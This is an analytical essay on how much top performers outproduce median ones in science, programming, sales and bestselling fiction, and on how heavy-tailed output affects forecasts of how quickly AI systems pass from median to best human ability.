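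The formula comes from counting units of output instead of people. The top 1% of people are those more than 2.33 SDs above the median on the logarithmic scale. Weighting each person by their output moves the whole bell curve up by σ SDs. The cut-off is then 2.33 − σ SDs above the new centre, and the share of output above it is Φ(σ − 2.33).

| σ | One SD multiplies output by | Person at one in 100, compared with the median | Share of the top 1% |
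|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| 0.32 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2% |
| 0.69 | 2 | 5 | 5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 105 | 37% |

All five distributions are heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense, but in the first one the top 1% produce hardly more than anyone else. For this reason, Daniel and Todd advise against asking whether performance is heavy-tailed and prefer to ask how large a share the top people have. Their review contains figures for many groups, including these:

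| Measure and group | One in 100, compared with the median | One in 1,000, compared with the median | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers over a career, scientists with long careers | 3.8 | 5.9 | 4.0% |
| Citations over a career, scientists with long careers | 7.5 | 14 | 7.2% |
| Box-office takings, top 200 film directors in the US | 5.3 | 14 | 7.1% |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, scientists with roughly above-average numbers of them | 16 | 80 | 26% |
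| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, authors with at least six weeks | 26 | 180 | 46% |

Paper output among career scientists is barely more concentrated than output in ordinary jobs such as cooking, where the top 1% produce 3.7% of the total. Success is much more concentrated among bestselling authors, the top 1% of whom account for nearly half of all weeks on the bestseller list.

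The rows cover different groups, and Daniel and Todd found that differences tend to be larger in groups that have already been through more selection, such as people who have published in *Nature*. The figures also come from fitted curves, so some describe people who may not exist, like the one-in-1,000 director in a group of 200. For the bestseller list, one program fitted a slightly heavier-tailed power law than another to the same data, which raised the estimated share of the top 1% from 46% to 71%.

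### Markets and copying

A novelist who spends 26 times as long on the bestseller list as another is probably not 26 times as good at writing. Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains how small differences in talent can lead to very large differences in income. This happens when several mediocre performances are a poor substitute for one excellent one and a performer can serve more customers at little extra cost. For example, few people want the tenth-best economics textbook if the best one costs about the same, and the publisher can easily print more copies of the best, so it may outsell the others many times over while being only slightly better.

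Rosen's theory assumes that customers can tell which textbook is best. If they rely on what other people have chosen, the most successful textbook may not be the best.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this in 2006 with a website where about 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the rest into eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started from zero. The songs were the same everywhere, so any difference between the worlds had to come from chance and copying.

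Downloads were more unequal in the eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and a song that was a hit in one world could be a flop in another. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of popularity. The song "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another.

Quality still had some effect on success. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did very badly in the other worlds, and the least liked rarely did very well. But for the many songs in between, the final ranking was a poor guide to how much people would have liked them without the download counts.

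The same process can affect citations. Scientists who need a reference for a well-known fact often cite the paper that everyone else cites, even if another is just as good. Early success can also bring a scientist better students and more funding, which help produce better papers. In that case, the differences in later output are real, but they do not come entirely from differences in initial ability.

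### Luck and the individual scientist

Scientists are easier to study than bands in one respect, because each writes many papers and a lucky hit can be compared with the rest. In 2016, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues compared the papers of 2,887 physicists who had careers of at least 20 years, at least ten papers, and no gap between papers of more than about five years. They found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers.

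To explain this, they used a simple model of the number of citations that a paper has ten years after publication:

citations to a paper = *Q* × *p*

Each scientist has a number *Q* that stays the same for their whole career. The luck factor *p* varies from paper to paper, and every scientist draws it from the same distribution. A simpler model in which all scientists have the same *Q* did not fit the data.

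Daniel and Todd calculated that a scientist at the 99th percentile has a *Q* 2.9 times the median, while a paper at the 99th percentile for luck has a luck factor 9.4 times the median. On a logarithmic scale, luck therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in citations between single papers. Over a career of several dozen papers, however, luck largely averages out, and most of the difference in total citations comes from *Q* and the number of papers.

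Daniel and Todd single out *Q* as the main reason that total citations differ so much. Their figures suggest that the number of papers matters at least as much, since it multiplies the total in the same way as *Q* and varies somewhat more (3.8 times the median at one in 100). If *Q* and the number of papers were unrelated, their product at one in 100 would be about 5.5 times the median. Total citations are actually 7.5 times the median, because luck also adds some variation and scientists with a high *Q* tend to publish slightly more.

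*Q*, which Sinatra and colleagues call an ability, includes anything that raises a scientist's citations throughout a career. A physicist may have a high *Q* partly because they work in a popular subfield at a famous university. *Q* also isn't perfectly constant. Liu and colleagues found in 2018 that scientists and artists have "hot streaks", short periods in which their work does unusually well, although these too seem to begin at random points in a career.

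### Predicting who will be at the top

If top performers got there by luck, nobody should be able to identify them in advance. Daniel and Todd therefore distinguish between how unequal past results are and how unequal our best predictions of future results would be.

These can have quite different shapes. Suppose that performance is the product of intelligence, which we can measure, and luck, which we can't. If luck is unrelated to intelligence, then

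predicted performance = intelligence × average luck

Average luck is the same for everyone, so our predictions of people's results vary exactly as their intelligence does. If intelligence is normally distributed, the predictions are too, even if luck makes the actual results extremely unequal. Similarly, someone with ten lottery tickets can expect to win ten times as much as someone with one, though the jackpot winner may receive a million times what either of them expected.

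In science, early results help predict later ones. Sinatra and colleagues estimated *Q* from the first six, ten or 15 years of a scientist's publications, and found that it identified future Nobel laureates better than total citations did. The number of papers was barely better than chance. But an estimate based on the first six years is only available 16 years into a career, because it uses citations from ten years after publication. And when *Q* was estimated from the first 20 papers, the model's predictions of later citation records were off by more than two standard deviations for roughly 40% of the most productive scientists.

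Past citations are an imperfect guide to skill because being cited may itself attract more citations. Tests taken in youth avoid this problem. Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) followed people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with a maximum score of 42. Each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.5% more citations later. At that rate, ten more points correspond to about 30% more publications and 55% more citations. The relationship was almost as strong among contestants who had earned their doctorates at the same university.

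They also found that a gold medallist from the Olympiad is about a hundred times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best programmes. Rare prizes exaggerate differences between groups, so this ratio doesn't imply an enormous gap in ability. Suppose that mathematical ability is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and that a Fields Medal requires an ability four SDs above the average of the people with doctorates. If the average gold medallist is 1.3 SDs above that average, gold medallists are about a hundred times as likely to reach the required level.

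Results from other tests also suggest that ability continues to matter at very high levels. Makel and colleagues (2016) studied people who had scored in the top 0.01% for verbal or mathematical ability before age 13. By 40, they had achieved at least as much on average as people from the top 1% had by 50.

Daniel and Todd's best guess is that predictable differences are often heavy-tailed in complex work, but they say this rests more on their general impressions than on the studies they reviewed. Their research left them slightly less confident that extremely heavy tails are common. In *How much do people differ in productivity?*, 80,000 Hours' summary of the review for people planning their careers, Todd expects future output to be less heavy-tailed than a naive reading of past records suggests.

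### What is left for skill

For scientists with long careers, *Q* gives a rough idea of how much skill could matter for each paper. A one-in-100 scientist has a *Q* 2.9 times the median, a one-in-1,000 scientist 4.1 times, and a one-in-10,000 scientist 5.5 times. Since *Q* also reflects reputation and circumstances, the part that comes from skill is probably smaller. Skill must also explain some of the differences in how many papers scientists publish, but working hours, funding and research group size contribute too. These figures suggest that ability makes the best scientists several times as productive as the median career scientist, but they give little support to a factor of 50 or 100.

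The gap is wider if the comparison group includes everyone who does research. Sinatra and colleagues left out people with short careers or few papers, while more than a third of the staff in Shockley's typical laboratory published nothing in four years. There is no comparable estimate for novelists or musicians. The music experiment suggests that quality has some influence on success, but nobody can infer from weeks on a bestseller list how much better one author writes than another.

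Small differences in underlying abilities may also produce a severalfold difference in output. A scientist who publishes 3.8 times as many papers as the median could be just 18% better at each of the eight things on Shockley's list. This doesn't establish how long a machine would need to make up such a difference.

Counting papers can also hide differences in skill, because it treats all papers as interchangeable. Some problems are too hard for almost everyone in a field, and a median mathematician might not solve one even with ten times as long. The person who solves it may publish no more papers than anyone else.

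## How far apart are typical and top programmers and salespeople?

Programmers and salespeople are easier to compare than scientists or novelists. An employer can give several programmers the same assignment and time them, and a call centre can count what each agent sells in an hour. Fame and copying affect these measures far less than they affect citations and book sales.

People in the software industry often say that the best programmers are ten times as productive as others. McConnell, in *What Does 10x Mean?*, calls a tenfold difference among programmers with the same experience one of the most replicated results in the field. *Star Performers in Twenty-First Century Organizations* (Aguinis and O'Boyle, 2014) quotes Bill Gates as saying that a great writer of software is worth 10,000 times the price of an average one. Mark Guzdial, on the blog of Communications of the ACM, distinguishes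 value from speed in response to a Google executive who claimed a 300-fold difference. He argues that an engineer may be valuable for understanding the business without writing 300 times as much useful code, and he sees little reason to believe even the tenfold claim.

### The 28-to-1 figure

The most famous number in this debate comes from *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968). The study tested whether programmers work faster with direct access to a shared computer ("online") than when they hand in a program and wait two hours for the results ("offline"). The subjects were 12 professionals with an average of seven years' experience.

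Each programmer wrote and debugged two programs. "Algebra" had to interpret equations typed at a terminal, and "Maze" had to find the only path through a 20-by-20-cell maze. Six people debugged Algebra online and Maze offline, and the other six did the reverse. Debugging time ran from when a program first compiled without serious errors until it handled a standard set of test inputs correctly.

The slowest person took 170 hours to debug the Algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. Debugging the Maze program took the slowest person 26 hours and the fastest 1 hour. The ratio for writing the Algebra program was smaller, at 111 hours to 7, or about 16 to 1. Working online saved time, but Sackman and colleagues thought the differences between individuals were perhaps the most important practical finding.

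Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, reexamined the raw data and found two mistakes, which another researcher had already pointed out in 1981. First, the ratio mixes people who worked online with people who worked offline, whose recorded hours include time spent waiting for results. Within either group alone, the largest ratio is 14 to 1. Second, three of the 12 programmers used assembly language, which spells out each step the machine takes, instead of the recommended higher-level language. Two of these three were the slowest of all. Without them, the ratio drops to 9.5 to 1.

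In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen compared only people who did the same task in the same working environment, which left groups of four or five. On average, the slowest person in a group took four times as long as the fastest. Aguinis and O'Boyle cite the 1968 experiment among their evidence for Gates's remark, but even its uncorrected ratios never exceed 28.

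### Best, worst and typical

A more basic problem is that a best-to-worst ratio grows with the number of people measured. Suppose the times for a task are lognormal with a σ of 0.6, which is about what the larger experiments find for a single programming task. The slowest of 12 people will then typically take about 7 times as long as the fastest. With the same distribution, the ratio will be about 20 among 100 people and about 38 among 500. One person who gets stuck through bad luck can also raise the ratio a lot. The ratio is of little use to forecasters who want to know how far the best people are from the median, because half of the gap or more may lie below the median.

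Prechelt proposed splitting each group into a slower and a faster half and comparing their medians. He collected 61 tasks from controlled experiments, with 614 participants, most of them computer science students. The typical member of the slower half usually took about twice as long as the typical member of the faster half, and the slowest quarter took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. In a field study by DeMarco and Lister, 166 professionals from 35 organisations did the same task, and the ratio between the halves was 1.9.

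If completion times are lognormal and the slower half of programmers takes twice as long as the faster half, a one-in-100 programmer is 3.3 times as fast as the median one on a given task. The spread was larger for writing programs than for understanding or modifying them.

The 1968 data look unusual by this measure too, with ratios of 2.4 to 7.2 between the halves. Prechelt suggests that programmers in the 1960s had more varied training than the students in later experiments. Working programmers may also have more varied training than students, since many have no degree in the subject. Experiments on students may therefore understate the differences in a real company.

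### The same person on ten tasks

Someone who finishes first on one task may have been lucky. To find out how much of the difference in speed lasts, researchers need to time the same people repeatedly.

Nichols (2020), in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, did this with records from a course run by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The students, mostly industry professionals, wrote ten small programs and logged their time. Each program took two hours or more and had to pass a fixed set of tests. Nichols analysed the 494 students who completed all ten programs in C.

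On one assignment the slowest person took 55 times as long as the fastest, but the people who came first and last usually changed from one assignment to the next. When Nichols ranked everyone from 1 to 494 on each assignment, the average person's best and worst ranks were 249 places apart. Of the 494 people, 482 beat the average time at least once, and 415 were slower than average at least once. Even with ten results per person, he could say with confidence only that the top 5% belonged in the top 20%.

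Nichols attributes about half of the variation in programmers' times to variation in each person's own performance. When a study times each programmer only once or twice, much of this within-person variation looks like differences in skill.

Jørgensen reanalysed the same records with a model that splits each result into three parts:

log of productivity = the programmer's general level + the ease of the task + a remainder

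Productivity here is one divided by the time taken. After removing differences between tasks, he found that 37% of the variance was not explained by each person's general level of productivity. In a second sample, 20 experienced Norwegian professionals did the same five tasks, which took between 4 and 12 hours on average, and the unexplained share was 36%. Some of this unexplained variance may reflect skill at particular kinds of task rather than luck. For example, a programmer who is unusually good at statistical calculations would do well on such tasks again, but the model gives each person only one general level.

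### From variance to a best-to-median ratio

The general level is what matters for comparing top programmers with typical ones over a long period. Its variance was 0.22 in the course and 0.13 among the Norwegians. The square roots of these numbers give a σ of 0.47 and 0.36. If general levels are lognormal, then

one-in-100 programmer ÷ median programmer = *e* to the power 2.33σ

which gives 3.0 for the course and 2.3 for the Norwegian professionals. On any single task, where the remainder also counts, the ratios are 4.0 and 2.8. If only half of the variance in the course lasts, as Nichols estimates, the lasting ratio there is 2.6.

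The fastest person overall in the course took 23% of the average time, which is about four times as fast as average. The formula predicts roughly the same ratio for the best of 494 people.

Jørgensen's correction for luck is too large. Across 21 tasks, the standard deviation (SD) of productivity averaged 55% of the mean. He subtracts 36% of this for luck, which leaves 35%. But the 36% is a share of the variance, which is the square of the SD, so the SD should fall by only a fifth, to 44%.

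Whether the slowest or the fastest people look unusual depends on whether performance is measured in hours per task or tasks per hour. This is why Nichols writes that a few very slow people cause most of the differences, whereas Jørgensen, partly using the same data, finds a long tail of very productive ones. Suppose that three people need 1, 4 and 16 hours for a task. Measured in hours, the slowest person is far from the other two. But in 16 hours they could complete 16, 4 and 1 such tasks, which puts the fastest person far ahead, even though each person is still four times as fast as the next. For takeoff forecasts, which concern how much work a better researcher or machine gets done, tasks per hour is usually the more useful measure.

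Jørgensen also found no sign that productive programmers pull further ahead over time. The differences were about as large among experienced programmers as among newer ones.

### What a short task leaves out

These ratios describe how fast people complete tasks that nearly all of them can do. When a task is too hard for most people, comparing completion times can completely hide the difference between those who can do it and those who can't. In one of Jørgensen's samples, only 15 of 100 professionals produced an acceptable solution to the hardest task. Among those 15, the only ones included in the ratio, the 90th percentile was just 1.26 times as productive as the 10th.

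Programmers who take equally long may also write programs of different quality. In the 1968 experiment, the slowest Maze program took 13 times as long to run as the fastest. Prechelt warns that in most of the later experiments some people saved time by accepting more faults.

Design choices matter for much longer than a few hours. Suppose two programmers each spend an afternoon deciding how a company's database should store its records, and one chooses a layout that saves each of 40 colleagues an hour a week for years. That choice is worth an additional full-time programmer, even though both programmers took the same time. An experienced programmer may also notice that a feature is unnecessary, and asking people to implement a specification doesn't measure this skill.

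The differences seem to grow somewhat on bigger jobs. Jørgensen describes a small web project that took 16 developers an average of 41 hours each. All had good ratings from earlier clients and had passed a trial task, but the 90th percentile was still 3.8 times as productive as the 10th. This spread was wider than on any of the shorter tasks given to the other two groups of hired professionals, but 16 people are too few to show how much of this is due to the size of the job.

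A study by Bryan, which Jørgensen also describes, covers an even longer period. Nearly 200 programmers worked on the same application at one company over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, about ten times as many per person as everyone else. One person completed 8.3% of all tasks, over 16 times the average.

This count does not establish the tenfold claim, because it measures how much each person contributed to one system, and some of them did not work on it full time. Someone who stayed for ten years would also complete more tasks than an equally productive person who stayed for one. Tasks differ in size too, and a manager might give the hardest ones to the best programmers, which would make them look less productive than they are. The difference in productivity at this company could be well below tenfold or above it.

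### Output in other jobs

*Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) tested whether workers' output varies more in jobs that require more complicated thinking. Excluding sales jobs, the standard deviation of output was about 19% of average output in low-complexity jobs such as delivering mail, 32% in medium-complexity jobs such as cooking, and 48% in high-complexity jobs such as medicine or law. These figures are for job applicants, who vary more than the people who get hired.

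Turning an SD into a best-to-median ratio requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. For the simpler jobs, a bell curve fits the data. A one-in-100 worker is 2.33 SDs above the average, which on a bell curve is also the median, so in jobs of medium complexity

one-in-100 worker ÷ median worker = 1 + 2.33 × 0.32 = 1.7

In low-complexity jobs, the ratio of top to typical output is 1.4. For example, the best cook in a hundred produces less than twice as much as a typical cook.

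The bell curve is a poor choice for complex jobs. Hunter and his co-authors found that it did not fit the data, and with an SD of 48% it would also give about 2% of physicians a negative output. If output is lognormal instead, the calculation has three steps:

1. σ² = ln(1 + 0.48²) = 0.207
2. σ = √0.207 = 0.455
3. one-in-100 worker ÷ median worker = *e* to the power (2.33 × 0.455) = 2.9

A normal distribution would have given a ratio of 2.1. The ratio for complex jobs is therefore between two and three, unless their distribution has a heavier tail than a lognormal.

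Daniel and Todd calculated from this study that the top 1% of cooks produce 3.7% of output, but the correct share is about 1.8%. For a 3.7% share, those cooks would have to average 3.7 times the mean output, yet Daniel and Todd estimate that even a one-in-1,000 cook produces only twice the median. With the corrected share, paper output among career scientists is clearly, rather than barely, more concentrated than cooking output.

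These data are also old. Aguinis and O'Boyle argue that modern work leaves more room for exceptional people than factory work did. A 1983 review by Schmidt and Hunter found small differences between workers, but Aguinis and O'Boyle note that 38 of its 40 studies came from manufacturing. In a factory, the speed of the machines often limits how much more one worker can produce than another.

### Sales

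Hunter and colleagues found that output varied considerably more in sales than in any of the other jobs. If, for example, sales were lognormally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the mean, a seller at the 99th percentile would sell 6.9 times as much as the median seller.

A salesperson's results depend on the customers as well as on skill. Someone whose territory contains twice as many likely buyers may sell twice as much with the same skill. A company that gives its best territories to its best sellers makes the skill gap between top and typical sellers look bigger than it is. Comparing each seller with others who have worked in the same territory would help to separate the effect of skill from that of territory.

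Luck matters most when sales are few and large. Suppose everyone on a team selling industrial machines is equally skilled and signs an average of four contracts a year. By chance alone, about one in 20 will sign eight or more in a year, and about one in 11 will sign one or none. A manager who looked at a single year would mistake this luck for differences in skill. Over ten years, the luck would mostly average out, and a salesperson's yearly average would typically differ from the mean by about 16%.

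Territory and luck can account for much of a high ratio. If they caused half of the variance in the logarithm of sales in the example above, skill alone would produce a ratio of 3.9 rather than 6.9.

Call centres avoid some of these problems. If each caller goes to the next free agent, everyone gets roughly the same mix of customers, and an agent handles so many calls that luck matters less. Aguinis and O'Boyle report power laws for call-centre representatives' sales, revenue and calls per hour. This describes the shape of the distributions but not the gap between the top agent and the median one. It is also hard to reconcile with Beck et al.'s finding that call-centre workers' average time per call is not heavy-tailed. The two results come from different workers, and the choice of unit matters here too, since halving the time per call doubles the number of calls an agent can take in an hour.

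### Comparison with science and books

The table compares these estimates with some of those for science and books. Its figures assume a bell curve for jobs of low and medium complexity, a power law for the bestseller list, and a lognormal distribution for everything else.

| Measure and group | One in 100, compared with the median | One in 1,000, compared with the median | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
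| Output in jobs of low complexity | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5% |
| Output in jobs of medium complexity | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.8% |
| General productivity, Norwegian programmers | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.5% |
| Output in jobs of high complexity | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.1% |
| General productivity, programmers on the course | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.2% |
| *Q* (citations per paper after removing luck), career scientists | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.1% |
| Papers over a career, career scientists | 3.8 | 5.9 | 4.0% |
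| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list | 26 | 180 | 46% |

Among programmers, people in complex jobs and scientists with long careers, the one-in-100 performer outperforms the typical one by a factor of roughly two to four. The close match between the programmers on the course and *Q* is partly a coincidence, because *Q* includes reputation and the programmers were doing routine exercises. Still, the researchers used very different methods, and none of the three groups comes near a factor of ten. Only the bestseller list does, and there the market magnifies any differences between the writers.

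A tenfold gap between the best and the median is still possible in a large enough profession. With the σ of 0.47 from the course, a programmer ten times as productive as the median would be 4.9 SDs above it, or about one in two million. With a σ of 0.8, such a programmer would be about one in 500, and a one-in-100 programmer would be 6.4 times as productive as the median. Measurements of short tasks support the lower σ, but researchers do not yet have comparable measurements for the years-long projects that benefit from good design.

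## Do heavy tails make the crossing longer or shorter?

A heavy tail may make the crossing far longer or have no effect on it, depending on what stays constant from year to year as machines improve. If the most successful novelists spend 180 times as long on the bestseller list as the median one, we can't infer from that ratio alone how long a machine that does as well as the median novelist will need to match the most successful.

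### A field of 1,000 people

In a profession with 1,000 members whose output is lognormal, the best member's log output is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, however large the standard deviation (σ) is. If σ is 1, the best member produces *e* to the power 3.1, or about 22 times as much as the median member. If σ is 0.3, the exponent is 0.93 and the best member produces about 2.5 times as much.

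Suppose that an AI matches the median member today. The formula for its crossing time depends on which kind of yearly gain is constant:

- If the AI gains *r* SDs a year, the crossing takes 3.1 ÷ *r* years.
- If its output grows by a factor of *g* a year, the crossing takes 3.1σ ÷ ln *g* years.
- If its output grows by a fixed amount *a* each year, counted in multiples of the median member's output, the crossing takes (*e* to the power 3.1σ, minus 1) ÷ *a* years.

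The table uses invented rates to illustrate this.

| Yearly gain (illustrative) | Crossing time if σ = 1 | Crossing time if σ = 0.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SD | 3.1 years | 3.1 years | 1 |
| Fourfold growth in output | 2.2 years | 0.7 years | 3.3 |
| One median member's output | 21 years | 1.5 years | 14 |

Different rates would change the crossing times but not the ratios in the last column. The heavier tail doesn't change the crossing time in the first row, but makes it 14 times as long in the last row.

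In the last row, the AI also spends most of its time near the top. In the heavy-tailed profession, it passes the one-in-100 member after about nine years and then needs another 12 years to match the best. An AI that gains one SD a year passes the same person after 2.3 years and then needs less than one more year to match the best.

Even very heavy tails add little time to the crossing if an AI's output grows by a constant factor each year. Judging by the lasting differences among programmers on the Software Engineering Institute's course, the one-in-1,000 programmer performs at 4.3 times the median. An AI whose output quadrupled every year would cross that gap in about one year, and the 180-fold gap on the bestseller list in less than four.

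### What is steady in AI progress

Nobody has tracked AI systems' output on a scale that would show directly which row is closest to the truth, and the common measures of progress use other units. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its general capability index has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in the time people need to do it, that models can complete half the time. In METR's original data, that length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, a factor of 3.3 a year.

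The first trend is linear and the second is exponential, but they can describe the same progress. When Epoch AI compares different measures, it takes the logarithm of METR's task lengths, which turns a steady doubling into a straight line. Neither measure is in human SDs or units of output. An AI that can complete tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily get twice as much work done, and 14 points on an index could be a large or small part of the gap between two professionals.

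Another approach is to start from effective compute and to estimate how far a tenfold increase moves an AI among people.

### Greenblatt's two conversions

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, offered two such estimates in June 2025, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* They apply to an AI company that has automated its research so fully that removing all but five or ten of its human researchers would slow progress by less than 5%. Greenblatt's median guess is that better algorithms would then add six OOMs of effective compute within a year. For each OOM, the company would get three times as many copies of its AI, and each copy would run 1.25 times as fast and be better at its work. Both estimates are for this last improvement.

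The first is in terms of rank, with each OOM dividing the AI's rank in a profession by 20, so an AI as good as the 1,000th-best software engineer becomes as good as the 50th-best. Greenblatt proposes this only for an AI already in about the top quarter. He extends the scale past first place by imagining additional Earths. An AI that improves its rank tenfold after matching the best person is as good as the best person across ten Earths.

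The second conversion is about 1.2 SDs per OOM, assuming ability within a profession follows a bell curve. Greenblatt says the figure sounds more precise than it is, and that he means a bit above one SD "with huge error bars".

The next table applies both conversions to a profession of two million people, starting from an AI that is 1.2 SDs above the median.

| Added effective compute | Rank if each OOM divides it by 20 | Rank if each OOM adds 1.2 SDs |
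|---|---|---|
| None | 230,000 | 230,000 |
| 1 OOM | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| 2 OOMs | 580 | 320 |
| 3 OOMs | 29 | 1 or 2 |
| 4 OOMs | 1 or 2 | Best of 500 Earths |
| 5 OOMs | Best of 14 Earths | Best of 1.7 million Earths |

The two columns diverge because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster and faster. Going from the median to 1.2 SDs above it divides a person's rank by about 4. The next 1.2 SDs divide it by 14, the next by 52 and the next by 200.

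The choice of conversion matters fairly little within the human range, but much more above it. In a profession of 1,000, getting from the top quarter to first place takes 1.8 OOMs by rank and 2.0 by SDs. In a profession of two million, it takes 4.4 by rank and 3.5 by SDs. Greenblatt guesses that the first AI to automate AI research fully will be about as good as the tenth-best human researcher in the field, or half an SD below the best. After six more OOMs, it would match the best researcher across several million Earths by the rank conversion. By the SD conversion, it would be more than six SDs above the best human, a larger gap than that between the median and the best of two million people.

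Greenblatt prefers SDs overall but thinks rank may be more accurate near the top of the human range, because machines have historically taken longer to cross it than SDs would predict. Above that range, he thinks converting by rank predicts progress that is too slow. For example, the best Go program anyone could now train with 10^25 operations might be three to eight OOMs beyond the first program to beat the best human, and he expects it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

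This example is weaker than it looks, because the rank conversion predicts the best of 8,000 Earths after three OOMs but the best of 26 billion after eight. A billion Earths is therefore too many for the rank conversion only if the true gap is less than about seven OOMs. The SD conversion reaches tens of billions after just three. (The Earths are not meant literally at these extremes. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably runs out seven to nine SDs above the median.)

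To turn either conversion into a crossing time, we need to know how fast effective compute grows. Greenblatt estimates that it grows about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 OOMs, before AI automates the research. If each OOM were already worth 1.2 SDs, AI would gain 1.4 SDs a year and cross the profession of 1,000 in a little over two years. Software improvements alone give a slower pace. Epoch AI estimates that they reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year, which would be worth 0.9 SDs. Language models' scores on a virology test have risen at about that rate relative to human experts.

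This calculation doesn't use σ, the spread in output, so if the SD conversion is right, a heavy tail doesn't lengthen the crossing.

### The evidence for one SD per OOM

Greenblatt's first piece of evidence is the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists both models' percentiles on exams designed for people. On a bell curve, each percentile corresponds to a number of SDs above or below the average. For example, the 40th percentile is 0.25 SDs below the average and the 83rd is 0.95 above it, a difference of 1.2 SDs.

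| Exam | GPT-3.5's percentile | GPT-4's percentile, without images | Gain in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 40th | 83rd | 1.2 |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate admission) | 25th | 62nd | 1.0 |
| GRE Verbal | 63rd | 96th | 1.4 |
| GRE Writing | 54th | 54th | 0 |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 10th | 90th | 2.6 |

Greenblatt used the first three exams in the table, along with the SAT (0.5 SDs) and AP Calculus (1.9 SDs), and concluded that GPT-4 was around one SD better than GPT-3.5. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, which gives 0.7 to 1 SD per OOM. This result depends heavily on which exams are used. Of the other two in the table, GRE Writing alone would give no gain from the extra compute, while the bar exam alone would give about two SDs per OOM.

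The bar exam result also depends on the comparison group. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez noted that GPT-4's gain on this exam was far larger than on any other test. OpenAI's 90th-percentile figure came from a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. According to Tech Brew (2024), Martínez found that GPT-4 would have been at the 69th percentile among people who took a recent July exam, and at about the 48th on the essays. The drop from the 90th percentile to the 69th is 0.8 SDs, most of the gain an OOM is supposed to bring, even though GPT-4's answers are the same.

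The second piece of evidence comes from OpenAI's later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives their results in simulated contests from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The model o1-preview was at the 62nd percentile of human competitors, o1 at the 89th and an early version of o3 at the 99.8th. Greenblatt describes each model as one SD better than the last, but the percentiles imply steps of 0.9 and 1.7 SDs. In terms of rank, the first step reduced the share of competitors ahead of the AI by a factor of 3.5 and the second by a factor of 55. The steps are more even in SDs than in rank, as Greenblatt says, although o1-preview was still below the top quarter, where the rank conversion is supposed to begin.

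It is also uncertain how much compute each step took. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much as o1, but Greenblatt considers it only plausible that the earlier step was also about tenfold. He is counting the compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from feedback on its answers. If the rest of the training didn't grow as fast, total compute grew by less than one OOM per step.

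Models can also move up the human distribution without further training. OpenAI built a version of o1 for programming contests that was at the 93rd percentile on Codeforces. When it generated many candidate programs and used an elaborate procedure to choose among them, it reached the 98th percentile, a gain of 0.6 SDs.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by self-play, suggests a much faster pace. Greenblatt read its progress off a chart in Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues' *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Between hours 15 and 40 of training, its rating rose from 2,400, about the level of the 1,000th-best human, to 4,000, slightly above the best. That gain is roughly 1.9 SDs for less than three times the compute, or more than four SDs per OOM. The rank conversion would have predicted that going from 1,000th to first takes 200 times the compute.

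Greenblatt doesn't take this figure at face value. Comparing hours within one training run can exaggerate the pace, and a larger version of the program, which Silver and colleagues trained for 40 days, seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. AlphaGo Zero also searched through possible continuations before each move. Without this search, the larger version's rating was 3,055 instead of 5,185. Greenblatt thinks training might add closer to one SD per OOM without search, and his overall estimate from this program is two to four SDs per OOM.

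Finally, he compares brain size with IQ. People whose brains are one SD larger than average score about 0.3 SDs higher. One SD of brain size is about 12% of volume, and 20 successive increases of 12% make a brain roughly ten times as large. If size corresponds to training compute, an OOM of compute adds 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs. If a larger brain also needs proportionally more training data, as an AI model does, a tenfold increase in size takes two OOMs of compute, so each OOM adds three SDs.

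The figure of 0.3 is reasonable. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* lists estimates of the correlation from 0.24 to 0.39, including 0.28 from a single sample of 18,426 people, though Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) warn in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* that reviews have disagreed considerably. The extrapolation is much more doubtful, since it assumes that a relationship among people whose brains differ by 10 or 20% would hold for a brain ten times the normal size. Brain size may also not explain all of the correlation, because, as Greenblatt mentions, people with fewer harmful mutations might have both larger and better brains. He gives the extrapolation little weight, but it does raise his best guess.

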